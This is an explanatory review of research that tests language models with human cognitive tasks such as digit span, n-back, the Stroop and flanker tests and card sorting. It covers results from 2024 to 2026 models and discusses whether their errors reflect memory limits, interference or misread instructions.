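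A model can also reverse a list by matching, but it has to take the digit to the left of the match instead of the one to the right. After writing 9, it finds the 9 in the list and reads the record attached to it, "preceded by 1". Veitsman and colleagues call a head that does this an anti-induction head. Repeated digits complicate this. To reverse 5, 2, 8, 5, 9, 7, the model writes 7, 9, 5 and must then choose the correct 5 in the list to match. The last two digits it wrote were "9, 5", but they are in the opposite order in the original list, so an ordinary search for "9, 5" finds nothing.

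Veitsman and colleagues proved that forward and backward copying are equally difficult within a formal model of what transformers can learn to do at any length. But when they tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models on lists of 10 to 50 letters and digits, the models were better at forward copying at every length and with every prompt. They attribute the difference to training on ordinary text, where learning what comes after a word is far more useful than learning what came before it.

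Two further experiments support this explanation. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying and hardly affected backward copying, and disabling the anti-induction heads did the reverse. The researchers then trained GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, to copy lists of up to 100 items without repeats. In both directions, it copied lists of up to 200 items perfectly, but its accuracy fell at the longer lengths when items were repeated. The training experiment used only one small model, but it shows that a poor backward span can reflect a lack of training.

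Tokenisation can also make reversal harder when several digits share a token. If 528197 is split into 528 and 197, the reversed list may consist of the tokens 791 and 825, which the model can't copy because they aren't in the prompt. *PTP* (2026), a study of how to reconstruct a prompt from a model's answer, avoids this problem by splitting text into tokens before reversing it. Veitsman and colleagues put spaces between characters to make each a separate token, and forward copying was still easier. De Langis and colleagues put commas between their digits, so tokenisation is unlikely to explain the low backward scores in their study either.

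Written reasoning does not reliably help. De Langis and colleagues found that it improved backward recall in some weaker models, though their recall was still well short of perfect. It did not improve reading span, and some models repeated the same reasoning without ever reaching an answer.

### Newer models and human-like limits

Wang and colleagues published results for newer models in May 2026. Their human participants averaged 6.88 digits forward and 5.90 backward. All nine models scored the maximum of 20 forward, and eight averaged more than 19 backward. The exception, Llama 3 8B from 2024, averaged 9.1. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model of about the same size, reached 20 backward with or without written reasoning, so size alone does not determine backward span. A test that stops at 20 cannot rank the best models, and the AIQ Benchmark uses lists of up to 1,600 items.

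Asking the models to simulate a person barely lowered these scores. A stronger prompt added that people have limited memory and sometimes make mistakes. The table compares the results from this stronger prompt with those from the four-slot notes.

| Model | Forward, reminded of human limits | Backward, reminded of human limits | Forward, notes only | Backward, notes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 | 17 |
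| GPT-5.4 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 19.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B, standard | 13.3 | 18.9 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 12.6 | 20.0 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen3 30B, standard | 20.0 | 19.0 | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 4.3 | 18.6 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 19.4 | 19.8 | 9 | 4 |

The reminder substantially lowered forward span in only three of the nine models, and all three then did better backward than forward. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B averaged 4.3 digits forward and 18.6 backward, which would be very unusual in a person. These models were unevenly following an instruction to make mistakes.

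Notes worked better. Several models came close to the human average of about seven digits forward. Llama 3.3 70B came closest, but it could not reverse a list at all. The averages are all whole numbers, which suggests that each model's score hardly varied from run to run, whereas people differ considerably from one another.

The models also made different mistakes from people. When people got a list wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time. Wrong answers from models reminded of human limits had the right number 87% of the time, because these models typically reproduced the whole list with one or two digits changed. Models working from notes tended to give only the beginning of the list. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71% of the time for people, 56% for the reminded models and 94% for those using notes.

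Wang and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 the complete answers of five participants. Its digit spans became more human-like when the answers came from the digit span test, but not when they came from a word memory test. The examples therefore seem to have taught the model what typical digit span results look like, without limiting its memory in general. So far, models can be made to produce human-like average spans but not to forget the way people do.

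### Does forward span measure memory capacity?

There is a reasonable case that language models have short-term memory. To repeat a list, a model has to keep some representation of every digit while it writes. A longer list takes more computer memory, and the context window limits how long the list can be. If short-term memory means the ability to reproduce recent information, a model that repeats 50 digits has plenty of it, and de Langis and colleagues interpret their results this way.

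The case is stronger for models such as Mamba, which are not transformers and compress their input into a memory of fixed size. Jelassi and colleagues proved that such a model cannot reliably copy random strings that contain more information than its memory can hold. Fifty random digits contain about 166 bits, so a model with much less memory than that would fail on most lists of that length. Even so, a fixed-memory model's span may be shorter than its memory allows. When the researchers trained models on strings of up to 50 letters, the accuracy of the fixed-memory models dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. Large pretrained Mamba models also copied text poorly, although their memories could in theory have held it.

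A transformer's memory grows with the list, up to the limit of the context window, so a longer list does not fill a fixed store. Hou and colleagues write that their digit span results "are not capacity estimates", because the digits remain visible. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) makes the same point about the n-back task, arguing that any limit must arise when the model retrieves and uses an item.

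The copying errors are the best evidence against the capacity interpretation. A string of 1,000 identical letters contains almost no information, and a person could remember it as "a thousand *a*s". If models were running out of storage, such strings should be the easiest to copy, but they are harder than random ones. The remedies are also evidence against a storage limit. Wen and colleagues changed how small models encode each token's position, after which the models copied strings hundreds of times longer than those in their training. Guo and colleagues used a different position code and got nearly perfect copying, even of repetitive strings, up to about 5,000 characters.

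Forward digit span measures how accurately a transformer copies a list it can see in full, so a score of 50 or 1,000 is not on the same scale as a person's seven. Backward span is more informative because it varies between models, but it tests only how well a model has learned a less common kind of lookup.

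## Do errors on the n-back task show a memory limit?

Many language models, like people, do worse on the n-back task as *n* increases. Psychologists attribute the decline in people to limited working memory. The decline in models is harder to explain, because the earlier letters stay in the context window, and a model that can repeat 50 digits should be able to look back three letters. Some errors occur because the model does the wrong version of the task. Others occur when the model follows the right rule but confuses the letter it needs with nearby ones. Neither kind of error means the model can't hold enough letters.

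### The task and the first result

Suppose a test-taker has to compare each of the letters T, K, K, R, K, R with the one *n* steps earlier.

| Letter shown | T | K | K | R | K | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, 1-back | none yet | different | same | different | different | different |
| Correct answer, 2-back | none yet | none yet | different | different | same | same |

A person doing 2-back has to remember the last two letters in order and drop the older one whenever a new letter appears. The second K can prompt a false match in the 2-back version because it repeats a recent letter at the wrong distance. Psychologists call such a letter a lure.

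Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the task to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. For each *n* from 1 to 3, they ran 50 sequences of 24 letters, with 8 matches in each. They scored the answers with a measure called d′ ("d prime"), which combines the hit rate (the share of real matches that the test-taker reports) with the false-alarm rate (the share of non-matches that the test-taker reports as matches):

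d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31% give a score of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Someone who says "same" equally often for matches and non-matches scores 0.

GPT-3.5's d′ fell steeply between 1-back and 3-back, to about 1. The researchers had chosen 1 as the cut-off for capacity, so they concluded that the model's working memory holds about three items. Human performance also drops markedly at 3-back, and they called the two limits "strikingly similar". The estimate did not change when they told the model after each letter whether its last answer was right, but it fell when they added random symbols to the letters. GPT-4 did far better but was too expensive to test beyond 3-back.

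The figure of three is weak evidence of a human-like capacity because it depends on a cut-off the researchers picked, and three was the highest level they tested. The main prompt also contained no solved examples, so GPT-3.5 may not have been doing the intended task.

### Which letter did the model look up?

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, reused the same 50 sequences for each *n*, but put a complete solved sequence before each test and had the model name the letter it was comparing. For the last letter in the example above, the correct 2-back answer is "R and R are identical". A model that writes "R and K are different" has looked up the letter one step back, which an answer of just "different" would not show.

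The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model named the right earlier letter. All the models except GPT-3.5 date from 2024.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 100% | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
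| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

When Hu and Lewis told Qwen 1.5 14B to do 2-back, it named the letter one step back almost every time, from the start of the sequence to the end. An examiner would explain the task again to a person who made these errors, because they suggest a misunderstanding of the task rather than a memory limit.

Gemma 2 27B began 2-back correctly, but about halfway through the sequence its 1-back answers overtook its 2-back answers. To find out why, Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with 1-back answers. The more of these it had in its context window, the more often it continued with 1-back. Correct earlier answers had a much weaker effect in the other direction. The model can therefore copy a few early mistakes and keep making them. Hu and Lewis report that GPT-3.5 also started correctly and then drifted, which would produce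 the low averages that Gong and colleagues had attributed to limited capacity.

### Misunderstanding or forgetting?

Hu and Lewis also measured which rule each model found most plausible. For every sequence, they wrote out the answers that would be correct under 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, and calculated a score for each rule:

score for the m-back rule = average of log p(letter m steps back)

where p is the probability the model assigned to that letter. Suppose the letters one, two and three steps back are K, R and T, and a model with 2-back instructions gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05. The logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −3.00, so the 1-back rule comes out ahead at this step. One such step could be a slip. If 1-back stays ahead on average over whole sequences, the model is probably following the wrong rule. A model that had the right rule but an unreliable grip on the letters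 should spread its probability over several of them, with the correct one still ahead on average.

Under 2-back instructions, 1-back scored highest for Qwen 1.5 14B, even after the model saw a solved example. For Gemma 2 27B, 1-back scored highest with the instructions alone, and 2-back scored highest once the example was added. For Llama 3.1 70B, 2-back scored highest with the instructions alone.

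The scores cannot fully rule out forgetting, because a model that remembered recent letters best would also favour 1-back. Two further experiments make forgetting much less likely. In one, Hu and Lewis gave Qwen 1.5 14B practice sequences of only four letters, which any model should be able to remember, and corrected its mistakes. In ten attempts it never got two sequences in a row right. In the other, they asked models to write out the current letter and the ones before it, and then compare them. Accuracy rose sharply, even for the weakest models. Hu and Lewis treat this as a different task, since people would not have time to recite the letters. But a model cannot recite letters it has forgotten, so the letters must have been available.

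Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, found the same confusion in a version that uses positions on a grid instead of letters. They gave brief instructions for 2-back or 3-back to Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, and to a related model that accepts images. The probabilities of the models' answers fitted 1-back better than the task in the instructions.

Hu and Lewis also tested Llama 3.1 70B, the best model in their study, on harder versions. At 10-back, it chose correctly between "identical" and "different" 72% of the time. When the prompt first showed it solved sequences from 1-back up to 10-back, this rose to 84.75%, and it named the right letter in 72% of its answers. These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance because they seem to include the first ten letters of each sequence, which have nothing to match. The percentages correspond to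 whole numbers out of 1,200, which is the total number of letters in 50 sequences of 24. If the model got all the easy answers right, it named the correct letter about 51% of the time on the other 14, up from 26% without the solved examples.

That is still far better than guessing among 20 letters, and hard to reconcile with a capacity of three. But accuracy fell as *n* rose, even though the correct rule had the highest score at every level up to 9-back. Hu and Lewis claim only that misunderstanding explains part of the poor performance.

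### What does 67% correct mean?

In the sequences that Gong and colleagues used, 16 of the 24 letters are non-matches, so a model that always answered "different" would be right 16 ÷ 24 = 67% of the time. A model that did 1-back perfectly when told to do 2-back would score about the same. With 20 possible letters, it would say "same" by coincidence about 5% of the time, so its accuracy would be roughly (16 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.05) ÷ 24 = 65%. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two failures from each other or from a complete loss of memory.

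De Langis and colleagues reported n-back results as plain accuracy and did not give the proportion of matches. They wrote that they had reproduced Gong and colleagues' finding, so they may have used the same proportion. If so, their 3-back scores seem much weaker than at first.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back | 3-back, points above 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 75% | 72% | 5 |
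| Gemma-2-27B | 91% | 72% | 69% | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 68% | 67% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 82% | 82% | 15 |
| Qwen2-7B | 99% | 89% | 85% | 18 |
| Qwen2-72B | 78% | 74% | 70% | 3 |
| People (rough estimate) | 98% | 91% | 75% | 8 |

Four of the six models are within five points of the score for always answering "different". The human estimate is not far above that score, but it comes from a separate experiment that may have had a different share of matches, which would change the score for always answering "different". Liang and colleagues used equal numbers of matches and non-matches, so always answering "non-match" would score only 50% in their test. On their smallest grid, almost every answer was "non-match" in more than half of the 1-back blocks.

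The 1-back scores are even harder to interpret as a measure of memory. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76% in this study but named the previous letter correctly every time in Hu and Lewis's, probably because they used a solved example and fuller answers. The n-back scores also do not match the models' results on other memory tests. Qwen2-7B was the best of the six at 2-back and 3-back, but it could not reverse any of the 15-digit lists.

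### Does attention impose a limit?

A more direct argument that transformers have a limited working memory is that the attention weights on earlier letters add up to 1, so any weight on the wrong letters leaves less for the right one. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, tested this idea by training very small transformers, with one layer and one attention head, only on the n-back task. These models learned the task from correct answers, so misunderstood instructions could not explain their errors.

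As training went on, the models put more of their attention weight on the letter *n* steps back, and their accuracy rose. For larger *n*, accuracy was lower and the weights were more spread out. Gong and Zhang measured the spread by entropy, the sum of −a log a over all the weights a, which is 0 if one letter has all the weight and 1.39 if four letters share it equally. They concluded that the spreading of attention might cause the limit. Most models with a second layer or more heads scored above 95% at every level tested, with only slight declines. Gong and Zhang warned against direct comparisons with large trained models.

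That warning was justified, because later work found that a second layer removes the problem. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) found that a two-layer transformer can learn working memory tasks perfectly. Gong, who led the ChatGPT study and the work with Zhang, reached a similar result alone in October 2026. The one-layer model's d′ fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back, while a two-layer model scored between 6.4 and 7.2 at every level. The second layer helps because the first layer can copy the letter from *n* steps back to the current position, and the second can then compare the two letters directly. Language models have many layers, so attention itself does not force them to fail at 3-back.

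Yet ordinary trained models do get worse as *n* rises, even when the researcher guards against misunderstanding of the task. Gong tested 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The prompt included three solved sequences, and the models saw the correct answers to all earlier letters, so their own mistakes could not affect later answers. The median d′ still fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Gong also checked which rule best fitted each model's answers, and found that it was the correct rule in 76 of 90 cases. The exceptions were all small models at 4-back or above. Qwen2.5-7B passed this check at 2-back and 3-back, although Liang and colleagues, who gave it no solved examples, had found it doing 1-back instead.

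Lures caused most of the errors. At 2-back, the models wrongly answered "match" for a median of 79% of the lures one step away from the correct position, compared with 4% of other non-matches. Gong found that when a model missed a real match, its most important attention heads had usually picked out the right letter. A simple classifier could also use the model's internal activations to tell matches from lures, with almost no errors at 2-back, though the model's own answers barely distinguished the two.

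To test the cause, Gong altered the models' processing while they did the task. Concentrating the attention weights of the top three heads raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of every earlier letter except the correct one raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. Erasing an equally large random part of the activations had no effect. The models had the right letter, but traces of the other letters interfered when they used it. Xiong and colleagues also attribute the errors to interference, and some theories of human working memory explain people's errors on lures in a similar way.

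The evidence about where attention goes is weaker for the largest model. In Qwen2.5-14B, the top heads attended elsewhere on 68% of missed matches at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. The task seems to involve more heads in larger models, so measuring only a few may no longer show well where attention goes. Erasing the other letters still raised this model's d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38. Gong's results therefore support the view that models of this size have a real limit on comparing one letter with another amid distractions. This limit does not correspond to a fixed number of items that a model can hold.

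### Models from 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues included 1-back, 2-back and 3-back in their memory tests and reported the average accuracy over all three. The second column of scores is from the condition where models could use only notes in four slots.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Notes only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen3 8B, standard | 100% | 83% |
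| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 100% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B, standard | 0% | 85% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 90% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 75% |
| People | 87% | |

With ordinary instructions, six of the nine models beat the human average. Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025, made almost no errors, so a test that stops at 3-back is too easy to measure any limit it may have. Larger models such as GPT-5.4 did slightly worse, but their scores are averaged over three levels, so we can't tell whether their errors increased with *n*.

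Forgetting cannot explain why the standard version of Qwen3 30B scored zero, because a model that had forgotten every letter would still guess some answers correctly. Qwen3 may have answered in a form that the scoring program did not recognize, or consistently misread what the answers were supposed to mean. Llama 3.3 70B's score of 32% is also too low for a simple memory failure. Both models did far better when they could no longer see the earlier letters and had to rely on notes, whereas a shortage of memory would have made them do worse.

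## Where do memory and attention fail in models that pass span tests?

Language models can repeat 50 digits because the digits stay in the context window. The window doesn't help when a model has to remember something that nobody has written down, such as a secret number. It helps less than one might expect when it contains hundreds of outdated versions of the same fact, or when the model has to ignore an obvious but wrong answer. Researchers have found failures in all three situations, though the best models of 2025 avoided some of these failures, mainly on tests presented as text.

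### Keeping a number secret

A person can think of a number from 1 to 10 and remember it without saying it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether 17 models from 2024 and 2025 could do the same. They define latent state persistence as keeping and using a piece of information over several turns without writing it in the context window. They argue that the n-back task can't test this, because a model can look up the earlier letters there.

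In their simplest test, the user asks the model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 but not to say it. After a standard reply that the model has thought of one, the user asks whether the number is, for example, 4. Each conversation ends after one question, and the researchers ran 200 conversations for each of the ten numbers.

A player who has really chosen a number says yes to that number and no to the rest. The chance of a yes to 4 is therefore the chance that the player chose 4, and the chances for all ten numbers must add up to 1:

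P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Someone who picks 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the other 40% would say yes to 7 with probability 0.6, to 3 with probability 0.4, and never to any other number.

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. They almost always said no, whichever number the user asked about. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were estimating the chance that a guess is right, which is low when there are ten possibilities.

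Three models had totals within 0.2 of 1, but this doesn't show that they had chosen a number, because a model that hadn't chosen one would also reach 1 if it said yes to each question one time in ten. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 for the range 1 to 10, but 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. When the only options were 1 and 2, it never said yes to either. Most of its yes answers in the main test were to 7, which is also the number people most often pick.

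In a second test, the model secretly chooses an object and answers up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it is heavier than a cat. The game ends early if no object fits all the answers so far. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its games. When the researchers reminded it of the object at every question and gave it the correct rankings by properties such as weight and size, it completed 27.5%. They take the improvement as evidence that the main difficulty is holding the object in mind. But GPT-4o still failed nearly three-quarters of the games when it didn't have to remember the object, which means that much of the difficulty must have another cause.

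In the third test, a magic trick, the model is asked to think of four numbers, repeat the list to make eight, set one number aside, and then move and remove others until only one remains. The steps guarantee that the last number equals the one set aside, so the model passes if it reports the same number for both. The table shows some of the results, with a dash where the researchers did not report a score.

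| Model | Total of "yes" chances, 1 to 10 | Trick, answering directly | Trick, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.09 | 2% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.20 | 26% | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 3% | 32% |
| o4-mini | 0.03 | – | 36% |
| o3-mini | 0.21 | – | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | – | 100% |

The last three are reasoning models, and two of them did the trick almost perfectly. The script for the trick includes the model's replies, none of which mentions a specific number. A reasoning model can therefore read all the steps, choose four numbers at the end and work through the trick in its notes. In the guessing game, it starts writing only after the question is asked, so it has no number fixed beforehand. This probably explains why DeepSeek-R1 was perfect at the trick but had a total of only 0.64.

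Huang and colleagues call written reasoning a bypass and compare it to a calculator, which makes arithmetic easy without removing the reason to test children's arithmetic. The comparison is fair if the question is what a model can hold without notes. In practice, the bypass may be enough, since a developer could have the model write its number in a note hidden from the user. Without such a note, a model's claim to have thought of a number is poor evidence that it has. The newest models in the study date from April 2025.

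### Finding the latest value among many old ones

Someone who parks in a different space every day may walk to yesterday's space by mistake. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier information gets in the way of remembering something newer. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested whether this happens in language models.

In one test, each model read a long stream of updates and had to give the latest value in each category. For example, after "fruit: plum; tool: saw; fruit: fig; tool: rake; fruit: pear", the correct answers are pear and rake. The full test had 46 categories with 3 to 400 updates each, in mixed order, so the longest streams contained 18,400 items. Every stream fit in the context window, and the instructions made clear that only the last value counted.

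Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log₂(number of updates)

Here *b* is the number of percentage points of accuracy lost each time the number of updates doubles. If *b* is 15, accuracy falls 15 points between 10 and 20 updates, and another 15 between 200 and 400. The largest models still had fairly high accuracy at 400 updates. Medium-sized models also started out perfect, but all except one fell to zero.

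Most wrong answers were old values from the right category. With few updates, models tended to give a value from just before the last one. As the number of updates grew, they gave much older values, and eventually words that had never appeared in the stream. This pattern resembles the n-back errors that Gong traced to interference from other letters.

Longer streams also contain more text, which could lower accuracy by itself. To separate the effect of length from that of old values, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, was almost perfect with two categories and got less than 5% right with all 46, so length can't be the whole explanation. But the old values also stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. It shows that accuracy falls when the model has to track more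 categories at once.

The order of the updates changed how accuracy declined. When the updates were grouped by category, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates and then dropped abruptly to near zero. Larger models could take more updates before this drop. Across 30 open models, size predicted resistance to interference, but context window length did not. The two together explained only 26% of the variation.

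Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation here than it was for the n-back task. Wang and Sun asked some models to describe the goal and say where the answers would be. The models correctly said the answers would be at the end of the stream, but retrieved them no more accurately. An instruction to forget all previous updates to a category improved accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and many wrong answers now came from just before the instruction.

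Interrupting the stream with a fake exchange worked much better. The exchange contained a question about the current values, a made-up answer and a request to start a new task. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. So models can discount old text when its format marks it as part of a finished task. Written reasoning did not help in three of the four pairs of models compared, and reasoning models often hit their output limit before finishing.

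People also suffer from proactive interference, but Wang and Sun cite earlier experiments in which, beyond a certain point, more old information does little further harm. One explanation is that people break the link between a cue and its old value before they store the new one. The comparison with models is limited, because the longest stream would take more than five hours to read aloud at one item per second. Giving people the stream in print would make the comparison closer. They could then search upward from the end for each category, which would be tedious but not difficult.

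The decline suggests that the models have trouble choosing the current value from many similar ones, even though all the values are still in the prompt. Wang and Sun interpret it as a limit on working memory, but the evidence fits the narrower explanation better, as it does for the n-back task. They finished testing in May 2025, so the results do not cover the best models of 2026.

### Ignoring the obvious answer

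The flanker test measures how well a person can ignore distractions. In the version that de Langis and colleagues used, the middle letter of a row determines the correct response. X and C require one response, and B and V require the other. The outer letters therefore match the correct response in X X C X X but conflict with it in B B C B B.

On rows with conflicting letters, six models from 2024 got 40% to 60% right, compared with 93% to 96% for people. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, and always following the outer letters would give 0%, so the models were not simply following the outer letters.

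Written reasoning almost removed the problem. The table gives the accuracy of two models with and without it.

| Model | Matching letters | Conflicting letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct answer | 94% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 98% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B, direct answer | 92% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 99% | 99% |

Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, still did poorly when it answered directly, so reasoning made more difference on this test than using a newer model. The models wrote several hundred tokens to solve a problem that takes a person less than half a second, and they wrote just as much when all the letters agreed.

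The type of flanker test matters too. Hou and colleagues replaced the letters with arrows, and their 54 models only had to say which way the middle one pointed. Conflicting arrows raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points in models and 5.9 in people, but the difference between models and people could be due to chance. In the letter version, a test-taker also has to remember which response goes with which letter. This may be why the models in the first study did so much worse, though the two studies also used different models.

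The Stroop test has a stronger distraction. For example, the word "red" appears in blue ink, and the test-taker has to say "blue". Most adults read automatically, so they take longer when the word and the ink disagree, but they still make few mistakes. Hou and colleagues wrote the test as text, with a label in place of the ink. Models scored 93% when the word and the label agreed and 56% when they conflicted, while people scored 98% and 93%. Models answered with the distracting word on 38% of the conflicting items, compared with 4% for people. The gap with people was much smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters. Only three of the 54 models reasoned before answering, so the study provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps on this test.

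Models resisted distraction poorly, but they were not clearly worse than people on every test of control. The same study included a go/no-go task, in which the test-taker responds to one colour and holds back for any other. Models responded on 25% of the items where they should have held back and people on 21%, again a difference that could be due to chance.

In June 2026, several outlets reported that leading AI models had failed the Stroop test. *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* (Allan, 2026) was typical. The research had been public since March 2025, when Patel, Wang and Fan presented *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025) at a neuroscience conference and Patel and colleagues posted a preprint. *PNAS Nexus* later published the study (Dolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*).

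Researchers showed models pictures of 5 to 40 colour words and asked for the ink colour of each. When the words didn't match their ink colours, GPT-4o got 91% right with 5 words, 57% with 10 and 15% with 40. People remain accurate even on long lists. Models were nearly perfect at reading the words, which suggests that they could follow a long list. In early results the team shared in January 2025, models also named the ink perfectly when rows of X's replaced the words, so they could see the colours. Accuracy fell to 75% with ordinary office words, which don't name a competing colour. Part of the problem seems to be that any readable word distracts the model from the ink.

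The main models in the study were out of date when the news reports appeared, but age alone doesn't explain the results. According to Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025, also did much worse on longer lists. Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack the executive control that people have. The flanker results are a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because models with the same kind of architecture did almost perfectly once they could reason in writing.

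### Card sorting in older and newer models

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well people adapt when a rule changes. They use feedback to work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number. The rule then changes without warning, and they have to notice this and find the new one.

In the study by de Langis and colleagues, each rule lasted for 10 to 15 cards. The six text models from 2024 got between 12% and 52% right, depending on the model and the prompt, while healthy adults usually get 70% to 80%. With the prompt closest to the human instructions, five of the six models learned almost nothing from the feedback. They scored between 30% and 32%, and choosing one of the three rules at random for every card would give about 33%, because no card matched another on two features.

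Their errors were also different from people's. When people make a mistake on this test, it is often because they kept using the old rule after it changed. Such errors made up 12% of all responses in healthy adults and at most 10% in the models. The models made fewer of them because they rarely learned a rule well enough to keep using it, not because they were more flexible than people.

Reasoning helped less than on the flanker test. A reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B did no better than the ordinary one. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, reached 53% with its best prompt, compared with 39% for the older Qwen2-7B. The two Qwen models differ in more than reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the gain.

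Haznitrama and colleagues got very different results from models released in 2025. In their version, the rule changes after five correct matches in a row. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of cards the test-taker needed, so six cards gives 0.83 and ten gives 0.50. Unfinished rules count as zero. The harder version adds background colour as a fourth possible rule.

| Test-taker | Text, 3 rules | Text, 4 rules | Pictures, 3 rules | Pictures, 4 rules |
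|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| People, earlier moves hidden | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| People, earlier moves visible | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

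Scores around 0.8 are close to the best possible. After each rule change, even a perfect player must get one card wrong to discover that the old rule no longer works, then guess between the other two. If every card distinguished the three rules, a perfect player would average about 0.79. Higher scores require some luck or cards that match on two features. The test is therefore too easy to show which of the best models is most flexible, or whether any is more flexible than people.

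The most likely explanation for the conflict is that GPT-5 and the other leading models were newer, more capable and allowed up to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per card. Size alone does not ensure a good score, because Qwen3-VL-235B did badly despite having more than three times as many parameters as the largest model in the earlier study. On the easier text version, it took an average of 43 cards to complete its first rule, while GPT-5 took six. De Langis and colleagues also compressed their larger models to fit the available hardware, which may have lowered those models' scores somewhat.

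The design of the test probably matters less here than for the flanker results. The newer prompts named the possible features and warned that the rule could change, but the older study tried prompts with similar advice and no model got more than 53% right. The older study also kept each rule for longer, which should have made high accuracy easier, since a perfect player would make only one or two mistakes in every 10 to 15 cards. But no model was tested in both studies, so the effects of model age, reasoning and test design can't be fully separated.

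Grok 4.1 Fast and o4-mini sorted cards about as well as people when the cards were described in words, but far worse when the cards were shown as pictures. The models could evidently follow changing rules in the text version, so their low picture scores do not show a lack of flexibility.

### People forget the boxes, models misread them

The spatial memory test of Haznitrama and colleagues, in which test-takers search boxes for hidden tokens, separates remembering from using what is remembered. Each token, once found, moves to a box that has not held it before. The harder version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token. The score is

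(tokens found ÷ tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors ÷ valid guesses)

Avoidable errors include reopening a box known to be empty and naming a box that doesn't exist. Someone who finds all the tokens but makes 10 such errors in 50 guesses scores 0.80.

People's average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, and participants named forgetting as their main difficulty. The models always had access to their earlier moves. On the easier text version, nine of the ten models scored a perfect 1.00 and the other scored 0.95. On the harder picture version, GPT-5 scored 0.63, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast each scored 0.005, and GLM 4.5V scored zero.

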